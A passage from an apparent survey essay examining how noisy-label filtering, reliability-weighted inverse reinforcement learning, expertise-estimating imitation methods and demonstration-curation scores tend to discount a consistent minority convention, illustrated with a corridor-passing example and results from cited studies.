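Whether trimming discards a group's examples depends less on the group's size than on its loss. If five people in the corridor formed a third group that also kept right, it would be smaller than group B, but trimming would discard only its slips. In COMPAS, the smallest set also happened to have the highest loss.

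Equalized odds disparity would not detect the harm to group B. It compares predictions across groups only among people with the same outcome, whereas people who follow different conventions have different outcomes. A model that always predicts "right" has zero disparity because it makes the same prediction for everyone, although it is wrong for almost everyone in group B. Roh and colleagues' results therefore show that trimming can affect groups unequally, but they do not measure the loss of a convention. Roh and colleagues also propose a corrected algorithm that limits each group's share of the kept examples, which requires group labels.

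### What later work found about rare classes

Researchers who train neural networks usually call the same idea small-loss selection. *Combating Noisy Labels through Fostering Self- and Neighbor-Consistency* (2026) describes it as widely adopted, and newer methods such as *Step-E* (2025) still sort the training data by loss in every pass and keep the fraction with the lowest loss. Some of the clearest recent evidence of its side effects comes from medical images, where some diseases are much rarer than others.

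Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, tested Co-teaching, which trains two networks at once and has each one pick low-loss examples for the other. They used about 7,000 training images of skin lesions in seven classes and mislabeled 20% of them. Co-teaching kept almost all the correctly labeled images of the largest class. For two rare classes, it discarded every correctly labeled image early in training, and its accuracy on those classes was zero. The correctly labeled images in those two classes had higher losses than most of the mislabeled images in the data set. Co-teaching kept most of the correctly labeled images in the other four smaller classes, so it did not discard classes just for being in the minority.

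Co-teaching also did worse overall in that test, with 73% accuracy at the end of training against 80% for ordinary training. With half the labels wrong, it did better, at 66% against 55%. Imbalance does not always make co-teaching fail. Ma and colleagues cut down a set of tissue images until the largest class had 100 times as many images as the smallest, then mislabeled 20% of the images. Co-teaching reached 88% accuracy and ordinary training 83%, but these are averages, and co-teaching could still have done worse on the smallest classes.

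Li and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Small-Loss*, found a more severe failure, also on images of skin lesions. Their dataset covered eight diagnoses, with about 54 times as many images of the most common as of the rarest, and they changed 40% of the labels to those of similar-looking conditions. Co-teaching was 68% accurate overall but never identified three of the diagnoses, including squamous cell carcinoma, which is malignant. Averaged over the eight diagnoses, it found 35% of cases, compared with 54% for ordinary training. Another of the three missed diagnoses was vascular lesions, which ordinary training recognized better than any other diagnosis, so those images were not inherently difficult.

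Li and Wang give three causes that work together. The common classes dominate the low-loss examples, the false labels fall heavily on certain rare classes, and the method ranks examples from all classes on one scale. When they changed 40% of the labels at random instead, Co-teaching did better than ordinary training (50.5% against 45.4%). It also did better on a more balanced set of blood-cell images (94.1% against 82.3%), even when cells were mislabeled as similar-looking types. Their setup may have made the problem worse, because they trained only a small classifier on top of a fixed image model. The losses of correct and incorrect examples overlapped by 53 to 61%, compared with the 20 to 30% they cite as typical when part of the image model is also trained.

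Instead of selecting examples by loss, Li and Wang kept those whose labels matched the predictions of a simple model trained on all the data. This method found 57% of cases on average and identified all three diagnoses that Co-teaching had lost. A simple model can learn to recognize a rare disease because the images differ between diseases. The corridor camera records no such clue, so the simple model would predict "right" for everyone, and this filter would remove the same 13 people as trimming does.

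Keeping easy-to-learn examples has a similar effect on smaller groups within a class. *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (2025) examined ways of choosing a small subset to stand in for a large data set. When the subset was very small, choosing easy examples often gave high average accuracy but systematically left out examples where a usual shortcut fails, such as a waterbird photographed on land. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) instead gave unusual examples extra weight. It found them using a signal other than loss, which flagged about 70% of them and 4 to 7% of the rest.

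Repeated selection can turn a small loss of representation into a complete one. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) examined models trained over repeated rounds on filtered synthetic data. The data began as a mixture with one small component. When each round's data replaced the previous round's, the small component disappeared in runs with 100 or 300 samples and almost disappeared with 500. When the data accumulated instead, the component shrank but survived. The filter compared examples with a reference sample and did not use their loss, so the result applies to trimming only by analogy.

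Disease classes differ from conventions because each image has a correct diagnosis. Robot demonstrations are closer to the corridor example. *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience* (2025) gives two reasons why a robot may struggle to learn some strategies when several people teach it the same task in different ways. The robot may be unable to copy a strategy reliably, as when someone picks up a spoon by the edge of its head and it slips. Or there may be too few examples to learn from. The second reason could apply to group B, with its 11 left passes, even if everyone agreed that keeping left was correct.

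## Reliability weights in robust inverse reinforcement learning

Trimming either keeps an example or drops it, but robust inverse reinforcement learning often uses reliability weights, learned numbers that set how much each demonstration influences the inferred reward. The method estimates these weights from the same data as the reward, and gives low weights to demonstrations that the current reward explains badly.

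Zheng, Liu and Ni (2014), in *Robust Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sparse Behavior Noise*, built such a method with taxi drivers in mind. Most drivers know the roads and take passengers to their destinations efficiently. Some are new and have a partly wrong idea of which roads are slow, and some take detours on purpose to raise the fare. Zheng and colleagues call this sparse noise because most demonstrations are close to optimal and a few are far from it. The new drivers fail by their own aims and the dishonest ones harm the passenger, but both make systematic mistakes rather than random ones.

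### How an action gets its weight

The method starts from the softmax rule with one change:

P(a in state s) = exp(α Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(α Q(s, a′))

Q(s, a) is the total reward a driver can expect after taking action a in state s, and the sum runs over all the actions available in that state. Zheng and colleagues call α a temperature, but it multiplies the value where T divides it, so it is equivalent to 1/T. When α is 1, its maximum, the driver follows the reward as closely as the model allows. When α is 0, its minimum, every action is equally probable, so the driver's action carries no information about the reward and doesn't affect the learner's estimate of it. The earlier Bayesian method that this one extends used the same α for everybody, whereas this one estimates a separate α for each action.

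The learner also needs a prior, an assumption about which weights are likely before it sees any data. Zheng and colleagues write α as exp(−γ²) and give γ a Laplace distribution, whose density is (b/2) exp(−b|γ|). Its sharp peak at zero puts many weights near 1, and its long tails put a few near 0. With b = 1.5, for example, half of actions start with a weight above 0.81 and about 10% with a weight below 0.1. A bell curve of the same height at zero would put only 0.4% below 0.1, so an action that fits very poorly would usually keep some influence.

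Weights and reward depend on each other, so the method alternates between them, a procedure called expectation-maximization:

1. Start from a guess at the reward.
2. For each action, work out which weights are plausible, given the prior and how well the current reward explains the action. Take their average.
3. Estimate the reward again, using these weights.
4. Return to step 2 until the reward stops changing.

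An action gets a low weight when the reward explains it badly, but the low weight also contributes to the bad fit by reducing the action's influence on the reward. Common behavior dominates the early rounds, when the weights are still similar, so it largely determines which actions later get low weights.

In the corridor, suppose each recording has its own weight and b is 1.5. The reward difference R − L that makes the 87 right passes and 13 left passes most likely is then about 3.6, compared with 1.9 without weights and with T set to 1, and 3.8 when fitting group A alone. The average weight is 0.31 for a left pass and 0.73 for a right pass. So the method nearly recovers the reward it would have found without group B, although how close it gets depends on b. As with trimming, group A's two slips count the same as group B's conventional choices, and B's one slip gets the higher average weight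 of a right pass.

### A low weight can only mean "acts at random"

When R is larger than L, the model gives a left pass the probability 1 / [1 + exp(α(R − L))]. With a difference of 3.6, this is 2.7% at α = 1 and rises to 50% at α = 0, the maximum for any allowed weight. The model can therefore describe someone who keeps right, someone who keeps right carelessly and someone who chooses a side at random, but not someone who keeps left.

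Suppose the camera films two people ten times each. The first passes left every time, and the second passes left five times. Ignoring the prior, the best-fitting weight is zero for both, although the first person is completely predictable.

Data can contradict this description. If the members of group B acted at random, about six of the twelve would pass left. Eleven did, and the probability of 11 or more doing so by chance is 13/4,096, or about 0.003. But an analyst can do this calculation only if they know which twelve people are in group B. A group of 74 people who always keep right and 26 who toss a coin would, on average, produce the same totals as the pooled record, 87 right passes and 13 left, so an analyst who sees only those totals would find nothing wrong.

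Looking only at the low-weight recordings does not help either. All 13 show a left pass, but they received low weights because of it, so their agreement is no evidence of a convention. Repeated recordings of the same person would be evidence, but the method returns only the reward and the weights and does not check whether random action fits the people it has discounted.

If α could be negative, the model could predict group B's behavior. It would then represent B's members as reliably choosing the side they like less. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, behavior alone cannot rule out strange accounts like this one.

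### Random walkers and vacant taxis

Zheng and colleagues first tested the method on grid worlds, simulated boards where each square has a penalty and an agent tries to reach an exit with the lowest total penalty. They drew the weights of 90% of the trajectories from a distribution with a mean of 0.9. The mean for the other 10% was 0.1, so those agents responded only weakly to the penalties. The method estimated one weight per trajectory to make the unreliable trajectories easier to detect.

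They compared the Laplace version with the earlier Bayesian method, which has no individual weights, and with their own version that used a bell-curve prior. The Laplace version recovered the costs more accurately than both, ranked the possible actions better and separated the unreliable trajectories more cleanly. But the simulation produced its unreliable trajectories by lowering α, which is the kind of unreliability the model assumes. The result shows that the method can detect near-random behavior, but not how it treats a group that consistently behaves differently.

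The second test used more than 3,000 real taxi trajectories from an area of Shenzhen, China, with about 500 road segments. Zheng and colleagues wanted to learn the burden each segment puts on a driver in time, safety and other factors that nobody records directly. In the training data, 10% of the trajectories came from cabs without passengers or were trips labeled by people as obvious detours. The test data, 15% of the total, contained no vacant cabs.

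The weighted method predicted the test trips much better than its two rivals. For many trips its negative log-likelihood was around 0.04, meaning it gave the drivers' actual choices an average probability of about 96%. It was also the best at identifying the vacant cabs on data from four days. Zheng and colleagues conclude that sparse noise is quite common in real routing data, but this does not follow, because they chose the 10% share themselves when they built the training set.

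Zheng and colleagues explain that the driver of a vacant cab is trying to find a passenger quickly, not to reach a particular place, and so chooses routes very differently. They write that such trips "can be deemed as anomalous for our purpose". These drivers had a goal, so their routes were not noise in the ordinary sense, but the method gave many of the drivers low weights, which in its model means that they were choosing roads more or less at random.

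Discounting the vacant cabs was reasonable because Zheng and colleagues wanted to recommend efficient routes to new drivers. A vacant cab circling a busy station provides information about where passengers wait, but counting its path as a trip to a destination would make the roads around the station seem like better routes than they are. They had also decided what they wanted to learn before fitting any model, and they could identify the vacant cabs without relying on one.

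Giving some demonstrations little weight can be a mistake when the purpose is different. An automated taxi also has to find passengers, and only the vacant trips show how to do that. Or suppose a city wants to learn local driving norms, and a tenth of drivers avoid a certain street during the weekly market. Those drivers are part of what the city wants to learn, because a norm is a fact about how people act and what they expect of one another. The weights would remove nearly all trace of them from the reward.

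An analyst who removed vacant cabs from the test set, as Zheng and colleagues did, would not detect this loss, because a method would score higher the more completely it ignored those cabs. That test is right for recommending routes to a destination, but a test of norm learning should penalize a method for ignoring vacant cabs.

Zheng and colleagues also suggest using the weights to detect fraudulent drivers. In the corridor, most of the people flagged this way would be following their own group's convention.

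### Where imitation methods assume a sound majority

Methods that imitate behavior directly can discount a minority in similar ways. One is RIL-Co, introduced in *Robust Imitation Learning from Noisy Demonstrations* (Tangkaratt, Charoenphakdee and Sugiyama, 2020). It trains a classifier to separate the demonstrations from the robot's own attempts, and rewards the robot for behavior that the classifier scores as expert. It also uses the worst-scoring demonstrations as further examples of bad behavior. As in Co-teaching, two classifiers choose these examples for each other, so each is less likely to reinforce its own errors.

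The proof assumes that experts supply more than half of the data. Let s be the experts' share and κ the share of the robot's own behavior that already matches theirs. With the recommended settings, the error that the classifier minimizes is

(s − κ/2) × (error on correctly labeled data) + a constant

As the robot improves, κ rises toward 1. If s is above one half, the bracket stays positive and the classifier learns the right distinction. If s is below one half, the bracket eventually turns negative and the classifier learns the distinction backwards. For a robot that should learn group B's convention, s is 0.12, so this happens once κ passes 0.24.

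Tangkaratt and colleagues define a non-expert as someone whose behavior earns less reward. Keeping left among people who keep left earns as much as keeping right among people who keep right, so this definition does not class the members of B as non-experts. But the algorithm never observes the true reward, and the proof relies on the experts' share instead.

Median-of-means behavior cloning, a version of plain imitation learning, also depends on the share of bad records. *Robust Imitation Learning from Corrupted Demonstrations* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2022) assumes that an adversary may have changed any share e of the records, as long as e is below one half. The method splits the data at random into small batches, calculates each batch's average loss, and trains on the batch with the median loss. The full version measures the loss against a rival model trained at the same time. Each batch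 may hold at most 1/(3e) records, so that most batches contain no bad ones.

With e = 0.13, the batch size limit in the corridor is 2.6, so each batch holds two recordings. About 76% of random pairs contain no left pass. The median pair therefore shows two people passing right, and the model that fits it best always predicts "right".

Liu and colleagues criticize an older method that weights each record by its probability under the previous version of the model. They point out that this can wrongly reduce the weight of a genuine, informative record that fits badly. Their own method does the same to group B, because the median batch leaves out genuine left passes as well as corrupted ones.

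Hussein, Petrik and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Maximum Entropy Behavior Cloning*, try to improve on the method of Zheng and colleagues, which they say can handle only about 10% random noise and no structured bad behavior. They give each demonstration a weight between 0 and 1, and the weights must add up to M, the minimum number of demonstrations the designer is prepared to trust. They then look for the weights that minimize the entropy of the resulting behavior. Entropy measures randomness, and is zero when everyone does the same thing and highest when all actions are equally common.

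If the designer trusts 87 of the corridor's recordings, the method can reach zero entropy by keeping the 87 right passes and giving all 13 left passes a weight of zero. If the designer trusts only 12, a set of 12 left passes also has zero entropy, so the objective favors neither side. Whether group B's passes can keep any weight therefore depends on M.

| Method | Condition on the sound data | Bad demonstrations in the tests |
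|---|---|---|
| RIL-Co, Tangkaratt and colleagues | More than half, by assumption | Output of five less successful versions of a simulated robot's policy, up to 43% of the data |
| Robust maximum entropy, Hussein and colleagues | M demonstrations, set by the designer | Random moves, or expert actions systematically reversed |
| Median of means, Liu and colleagues | More than half, by assumption | Extreme or uniformly random actions, up to 20% of the data |

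All three methods did well in these tests while the sound data were in the majority. The reversed actions come closest to a minority convention. In a simulated task of driving a car out of a valley, Hussein and colleagues created bad demonstrations by swapping actions 0 and 1, which made them as consistent as the good ones. The method gave them a weight of zero, and accuracy stayed the same. Once reversed demonstrations outnumbered correct ones, the learned behavior became about as bad as random. Random demonstrations were easier to detect, and in a small grid world the method rejected three of them and kept the two correct ones.

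Keeping left is keeping right with the actions reversed, so this method would treat group B's recordings much like the reversed car data. The two differ only in their outcomes, which the method does not take as input.

One result from the same grid world favors group B. When Hussein and colleagues supplied two correct demonstrations that took different routes, the method weighted them equally and learned a mixture of both. It can therefore keep two ways of doing a task, but that run included no bad demonstrations and neither route was in the minority.

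### The newest methods and what they were tested on

Most of the newer tests also use artificially degraded demonstrations. *AWLS* (2026), which presents a method for training robot hands, made poor demonstrations by adding noise to an expert's actions until the success rate fell from nearly 100% to below 20%. These demonstrations differ from the good ones mainly in quality.

In *Restoring Noisy Demonstration for Imitation Learning with Diffusion Models*, Chen, Yong and Sun (2025) make a "majority-clean assumption" that at least half of the data is sound. Their method treats the most typical half of the states and of the actions as clean and flags the rest. On a task where a robot arm lifts an object, it succeeded 90.5% of the time. The success rate fell to 32.6% when the method kept 40% as clean, and to 3% when it kept 30%.

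If a state looks clean but the action looks wrong, the method uses a generative model trained on the clean data to replace the action with one that suits the state, instead of dropping the flagged data. A left pass in the corridor combines an ordinary state with an unusual action, so the method could rewrite it as a right pass. Group B's recordings would then become more evidence for keeping right, which is worse for the group than deleting them.

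The filter might not discard the paths on the left. It compares how crowded the data are around each point with how crowded they are around its nearest neighbors, and its designers chose it partly to protect rare but essential actions such as closing the gripper. If the camera recorded whole paths, eleven similar paths on the left could form a cluster dense enough to pass as clean. The tests do not show whether this would happen. Their most consistent errors shifted every corrupted reading by the same amount, as a faulty sensor might, and in those tests the restored values were closer to the truth. In one of them, the method raised success from 8.8% to 76.4%.

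Other new methods replace the majority assumption with a small set of trusted examples. In Pandian and Baheri (2025), *Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning*, a classifier compares each recording with a vetted reference set. The recording's weight is the ratio of its probability in the reference set to its probability in all the data, capped at 2. The method worked even when every training recording was corrupted, although the corruption was again synthetic, consisting of noisy states and actions, shuffled sequences and inverted rewards.

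In the corridor, the weights depend on who supplies the reference set. If it reflects group A's habits, a left pass gets a weight of 0.17 and a right pass 1.12. If it reflects group B's, a left pass gets the maximum of 2 and a right pass 0.10, and the refitted model passes left 76% of the time. A group with 12% of the data can thus determine the outcome if someone counts its members as the experts.

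*Quality over Quantity* (2026) also relies on trusted examples. It scores each training example by how much it helps the model predict them, using the largest improvement on any one trusted example rather than the average. This is useful for a minority because a left pass would score well if just one trusted recording showed someone keeping left, whereas an average would dilute its score with all the recordings of people keeping right.

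Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, object to fitting by likelihood because it tends to assign higher rewards to frequent behavior, whether or not that behavior is good. In their method, the analyst declares how far from optimal each demonstrator may be, and the method keeps every reward compatible with all the declarations. If the analyst declares all 100 people in the corridor nearly optimal, the only rewards left are those that make the two sides almost equally good. Group B counts in full, and the result is correct, since either side would have worked equally well. But a robot could not tell from such a reward which side to take when it meets someone.

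*Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents the strongest challenge to the majority assumption. Its method assumes that all demonstrators mix the same two policies, one optimal and one not, in different proportions. It finds the two policies by learning to predict which demonstrator produced each action. In one test, six simulated demonstrators acted optimally only 5 to 15% of the time. On a simulated four-legged robot, the method earned a reward of 5,932, compared with 1,473 for behavior cloning and 2 for a method of the RIL-Co type. Training on the optimal actions alone earned 5,542.

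The bad actions in this test were consistent because they came from a real policy at an early stage of training, yet the method still recovered the good policy when the bad one was in the majority. That is encouraging for group B, but the test did not include two groups that each act well in their own way. A test that did would be hard to build from real recordings. *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience* notes that successful ways of grasping an object vary continuously in angle, contact point and force, so even experts may struggle to sort them into separate strategies.

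Pan and colleagues also found that their method can separate the two policies but mislabel which is optimal. They therefore ask an expert to check a few actions, and swap the labels if most of the answers disagree with them. The main experiments used five actions, though one worked about as well. With several recordings of each person in the corridor, the method might well separate keeping right from keeping left. If the expert came from group A, the method would then rate members of B as acting optimally about one time in twelve. An expert from group B would reverse the scores, and the robot would learn to keep left.

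## Estimating the skill of demonstrators

The weighting methods described so far need no record of who supplied each demonstration. Other methods use this record to estimate each person's skill. Because they have several observations per person, they can tell a stable habit from a slip, but they treat every stable difference between people as someone's lack of skill.

### Expertise as distance from random choice

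*Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev, Shih and colleagues, 2022) introduced ILEED, which learns each person's expertise together with the behavior to imitate. Its example is a program that learns chess from a large collection of games. The records show who played each game but not how good the players are, so the program has to work out whose moves to follow.

ILEED assumes that there is one best policy, meaning a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A person's expertise ρ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how far the person follows that policy instead of choosing at random:

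P(a) = ρ P\*(a) + (1 − ρ)/n

P\* is the best policy and n is the number of available actions. Expertise can depend on the situation, since someone may wash dishes well but vacuum badly. The method estimates the policy and each demonstrator's expertise together, adjusting both to make the recorded actions as probable as possible. For continuous movements, such as those of a robot arm, low expertise widens the spread of actions around the best ones.

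Suppose the corridor camera films each of the 100 people many times, and each passes right as often as their group does. If the best policy favors the right, the formula, like a reliability weight, can give a left pass a probability of at most one half, which it reaches at ρ = 0. The best fit therefore makes group A's habit the best policy, gives A's members an expertise near 1 and gives all of B an expertise of zero. Treating B as the experts would fit far worse because A is the larger group, and the model would have to describe its 88 consistent members as choosing sides at random.

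ILEED does not always favor the majority, though. In one test, nine of ten simulated demonstrators acted almost entirely at random and one acted well. On a board with obstacles to avoid, ILEED earned a reward of 0.91 out of a possible 1, while plain imitation earned 0.18. One consistent person can outweigh nine erratic ones because the erratic ones do not agree on any alternative, but the other 88 people outweigh Group B because they are consistent too.

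The results on human data were more modest. Robomimic is a public benchmark of robot demonstrations. In its Square task, an operator steers a robot arm to place a square nut on a rod. Six operators in three skill tiers supplied 300 recordings. Beliaev and colleagues trained on seven combinations of the tiers, and ILEED succeeded 66.4% of the time on average, against 61.6% for the strongest imitation method. When trained on all 300 recordings, the two methods tied at 78.0%, although one might expect estimating skill to help most there.

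The estimates track real skill. On chess endgames, Beliaev and colleagues sorted players into five groups by rating and hid the ratings from ILEED. The players' expertise, as ILEED estimated it, rose with each higher-rated group, from 0.9207 to 0.9329. In another test, three simulated demonstrators were each expert at one task and acted almost at random on the other two. ILEED combined their strengths and scored 0.70 over the three tasks, while the best single demonstrator scored 0.44.

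Pan and colleagues criticize ILEED for modeling poor behavior as uniformly random, which leaves out errors that follow a pattern. Their own method can model such errors, but it keeps revising its estimates until the demonstrators' expertise levels differ by a set amount, so it assumes that some demonstrators are better than others.

### A reward bias for each person

Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, make a similar objection to ILEED and extend it to rewards. Their method, IRLEED, allows each person to pursue a somewhat different reward. For the corridor, fix the reward for passing left at zero. Person i then passes right with probability

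P(right) = 1 / [1 + exp(−βᵢ (t + bᵢ))]

Here t is the "true" reward for passing right, which everyone shares, and bᵢ is the person's reward bias, the estimated difference between their own reward and the true one. The precision βᵢ serves as 1/T in the softmax rule. Unlike a reliability weight, this model can describe someone who keeps left, by giving them a bias negative enough to make t + bᵢ negative.

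Most of the tests used simulated people. In one, Beliaev and Pedarsani used a small board with a reward on each square. They generated five demonstrators at a time, drew their biases from a bell curve centered on zero, and tried 121 combinations of precision and bias. IRLEED's policy earned 30.3% more on average than the policy from ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which in this setting does no better than the average demonstrator. The gain was largest when demonstrators acted precisely on a biased reward. In a simulated spacecraft landing with three imprecise and biased demonstrators, IRLEED earned 1.34 times the best demonstrator's return, compared with 0.84 times for ILEED and 0.81 times for IQ, the method IRLEED builds on. With good demonstrators, the three methods performed about equally.

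A test with human data supports the idea of separate biases. Beliaev and Pedarsani combined Atari games played by a trained program with games played by skilled people. The people scored higher than the program (1,801 against 1,285 in Space Invaders), but their games came from browser screenshots with different colors and timing, a consistent difference unrelated to skill. No method learned much from the human games alone. Adding them to the program's games raised IRLEED's score from 768 to 910, while IQ's score stayed at about 755.

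### Why the data do not fix the "true reward"

Suppose that repeated filming has established everyone's own reward for passing right, which is +w for each member of A and −w for each member of B. With w = 3, people take their usual side 95% of the time. Set every precision to 1. The recordings then determine the sum t + bᵢ for each person, but not how to divide it. For any constant c,

(t + c) + (bᵢ − c) = t + bᵢ

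Adding c to the true reward and subtracting c from every bias leaves every predicted choice unchanged. More footage cannot show which version is correct, because both predict the same choices. Beliaev and Pedarsani acknowledge that the true reward is not the only solution and offer no guarantee of recovering it.

The fitting procedure still has to return some value of t. In the version that Beliaev and Pedarsani published in April 2025, each step changes a person's bias in proportion to their precision times the gap between their observed and predicted behavior. The same step changes the shared reward by the sum of these terms over everybody. If all values start at zero, all precisions are 1 and the step sizes are equal, t therefore equals the sum of the biases throughout. When fitting ends, A's biases are w − t and B's are −w − t, so

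t = 88(w − t) + 12(−w − t)

This gives 101t = 76w, so t ≈ 0.75w. The estimated bias is about +0.25w for A's members and about −1.75w for B's, which is seven times as large in magnitude. Although none of B's twelve members chose badly, they are all rated the least accurate people in the corridor.

Other choices by the designer give other values:

| How the designer chooses t | True reward | A's bias | B's bias |
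|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient steps from zero, equal step sizes | +0.75w | +0.25w | −1.75w |
| Shared reward first, then biases (w = 3) | +0.56w | +0.44w | −1.56w |
| Smallest total of squared biases | +0.76w | +0.24w | −1.76w |
| Smallest total of absolute biases | +w | 0 | −2w |
| Group B declared the experts | −w | +2w | 0 |

All five rows predict the 100 people's choices equally well. The second row follows the order Beliaev and Pedarsani used on the simulated board, where they fitted the shared reward first and then adjusted biases and precisions. In the corridor, the first stage returns the pooled estimate, and fully adjusting the biases afterwards does not change that estimate.

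The third row corresponds to a safeguard against a solution in which the shared reward is zero and bias explains everyone's behavior entirely. Beliaev and Pedarsani note that nothing in the basic objective prevents this. In the neural-network versions they therefore penalize the squared size of the biases, assuming that people's rewards differ only slightly from a common one. A light penalty on squared size selects the average of the individual rewards as the shared reward. A penalty on absolute size selects the median instead, which treats group A as entirely unbiased and only group B as in error. Beliaev and Pedarsani suggest trying other penalties to see which assumptions suit which data.

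Averaging worked on the simulated board because the simulated biases were independent and centered on zero, so they tended to cancel. Twelve people who share one convention have the same bias, so averaging across them does not remove it.

Also learning the precisions can make things worse for group B. In the second row, when the shared reward has reached 0.56w and the biases are still zero, the model predicts that everyone passes right 84% of the time, but members of B do so 5% of the time. The published gradient then lowers B's precision and raises A's. Since precision multiplies each person's influence on the shared reward, B starts to lose influence before its biases have adjusted enough to account for its behavior.

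### Which reward the robot uses

IRLEED's fit does keep B's convention, which is an advantage over trimming and reliability weights. For each of the twelve, t + bᵢ still comes to −w, whichever row of the table the designer uses, so the model correctly predicts that they will keep left. An analyst who plotted the biases would see 88 people at one value and twelve at another, which looks like two conventions rather than a range of skill.

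The reply holds only if somebody uses the individual rewards. IRLEED is meant to find one good policy, and on the simulated board Beliaev and Pedarsani evaluated the policy derived from the shared reward alone. A corridor robot built this way would not use the twelve biases estimated in training. With t = 0.75w and w = 3, it would pass right 91% of the time if it sampled its actions, and always if it chose the action with the higher shared reward.

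A designer could instead run the robot on t + bᵢ when it meets person i, but the robot would have to recognize that person, and they would have to have been filmed before. With a stranger, the robot would have to guess which cluster of biases applies, which is the same problem as choosing from a list of candidate answers. If it fell back on the shared reward, it would keep right with every new member of B.

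Neither paper includes a smaller group of demonstrators who do the task as well as the majority but in a different way. The simulated demonstrators had random actions, independent biases or different amounts of training, and the human operators differed in skill or in how they were recorded.

### Scores that filter recordings before training

Engineers often score each recording directly instead of modeling the people who made it, then train on the best-scoring recordings. Three kinds of score recur in recent work on robots. Smoothness scores measure how evenly the robot's hand moves. Spectral power treats the movement as a signal and adds up its strength at all frequencies. An isolation forest repeatedly splits the data at random and flags as outliers the recordings that end up alone after few splits.

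Spectral power has produced the largest reported gains. Sojib and colleagues tested their score on Robomimic and on Layman2, a set of recordings by 15 non-experts, and kept the better-scoring half each time. On Layman2's can-moving task, with the robot's state as input, success rose from 31% to 86%, compared with 71% when filtering by the quality labels. Averaged over eight combinations of data, task and input, success rose from 58% to 74%. In the microwave study with five older adults, the robot learned from one person's recordings at a time. Dropping the worst 40% raised average success from 15% to 38%, and success improved for every participant.

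Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CuraEval*, worked out what this score measures. By a standard identity, the total power over all frequencies depends only on the recorded positions and not on their order:

score = T² × (average squared distance from the origin)

T is the number of samples in the recording. Shuffling the samples of a smooth movement into a zigzag would not change the score. The average distance varied little within each task, so the score was almost purely a measure of duration. On Square, ranking recordings by score gave nearly the same order as ranking them by length (a correlation of 0.999), and the two criteria selected the same 150 of the 300 recordings.

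In the corridor, a ranking by duration would single out slow walkers but not group B, whose members take about as long to pass as anyone else. Adam, the fast wheelchair user whom a smoothness score might reject, could get through this filter. The retirement-facility participants could rank low in a pool shared with younger people, even where their extra time reflected caution rather than error.

Bassi (2026), in *Smoothness Ranks Skill, Not Success*, found the same dependence in a smoothness score from *Learning from the Best*. Rehabilitation researchers developed the score to compare patients' reaching movements with healthy people's. Bassi measured how often it ranked a skilled operator's recording above a less skilled one's. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1. On Robomimic's can task, the score reached 0.952 and duration alone reached 0.957. The less skilled operators took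 304 steps on average and the skilled ones 143. Among 40 recordings of similar length, the smoothness score fell to 0.628, while average jerk, a cruder measure of abruptness, reached 0.896. Only seven of the 40 came from less skilled operators, but the same reversal appeared on Square.

Bassi then tested the smoothness score on 3,900 machine-generated attempts, all 150 steps long, of which 18.4% had succeeded. It did slightly worse than guessing at picking out the successes (0.454). A second score from *Learning from the Best*, which measures how far a movement strays from a smoothed copy of itself, tended to rank failures above successes (0.376). Failed attempts mostly hovered near the object, and a smooth curve follows hovering more easily than the decisive movement of a successful grasp. Training on the recordings that this second score rated best gave 24% success, compared with 36% for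 a random selection of the same size. *Learning from the Best* restricts its method to recordings that have already succeeded and warns that a smooth movement can still be a poor one, so the test with failures goes beyond what it recommends.

### Unusual recordings and harmful ones

Bedi (2026), in *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics*, separately examined whether a score finds the bad recordings and whether the robot improves once they are removed, two questions that a single accuracy figure combines. The test used a simple simulated task of picking up an object and carrying it to a goal, and 40% of the recordings were bad. Some had small disturbances, such as shaking or an early cut-off. Others had one decisive error, in which the gripper opened on the way and dropped the object.

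A follow-up, *What Demonstration Curation Metrics Do to Your Policy* (Bedi, 2026), moved the early-release error to a more realistic simulator and made 80% of the recordings bad. Its detection figures are for recordings cut to the same length, because before the cut five of the seven scores measured little besides duration.

| Error in the recordings | Score | Detection (0.5 = guessing) | Success after filtering | Success without filtering | Success with good recordings only |
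|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small disturbances | Isolation forest | 0.97 | 71% | 55% | 72% |
| Early release | Isolation forest | 0.54 | 35% | 36% | 63% |
| Early release | Smoothness | 0.24 | 27% | 36% | 63% |
| Early release | Distance to nearest neighbors | 0.86 | 48% | 36% | 63% |
| Early release, second simulator | Timing of gripper opening | 0.80 | 13% | 3% | 93% |
| Early release, second simulator | Similarity to the average clean path | 0.64 | 90% | 3% | 93% |

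The isolation forest flagged recordings that looked strange but missed the ones that taught the robot to drop things. Shaky movements partly average out during training, but a wrong action at the same stage of the task in every bad recording does not. Ranking by smoothness placed recordings of dropped objects above those of successful carries. The robot succeeded less often after smoothness filtering, but the difference is within the variation between training runs, and Bedi treats it only as a trend.

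In the second simulator, the score that best detected the error produced one of the worst robots. It is unclear how much of this was due to the scores. Each filter kept 60 of 80 recordings, and only 16 of the 80 were good, so even a perfect ranking would have left 44 bad recordings in the training set. Some filters still raised success from 3% to about 90%, which suggests that training was close to a tipping point. Training was also unstable. *Phase-Localized Curation Does Not Help* (Bedi, 2026) reports that on one task, five training runs with the same filter succeeded 90%, 3%, 0%, 97% and 100% of the time.

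That third study tested whether scoring each phase of the task separately would work better, since an early release affects only the lift. This strategy was the worst on two of the three tasks and was not the best on any. Averaging one informative score with three uninformative ones hid the error.

None of these studies includes a convention, but their scores would differ in how they treat one. A score based on distance from the average clean path would flag group B, because its members walk on the left and the average path is on the right. A nearest-neighbor score might not flag B if the comparison set includes some of its members' paths. In the second simulator, Bedi built that set from recordings already known to be clean, so the outcome would again depend on which recordings were trusted.

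### Filtered sets against the full data

Xu and colleagues have made the most careful comparison so far. They scored Robomimic recordings in several ways and trained robots on the best 25%, 50% or 75% under each score. They then compared these robots with ones trained on a random selection of the same size and on all 300 recordings. The main experiment took 267 training runs. No filtered set reliably beat the full data on any task.

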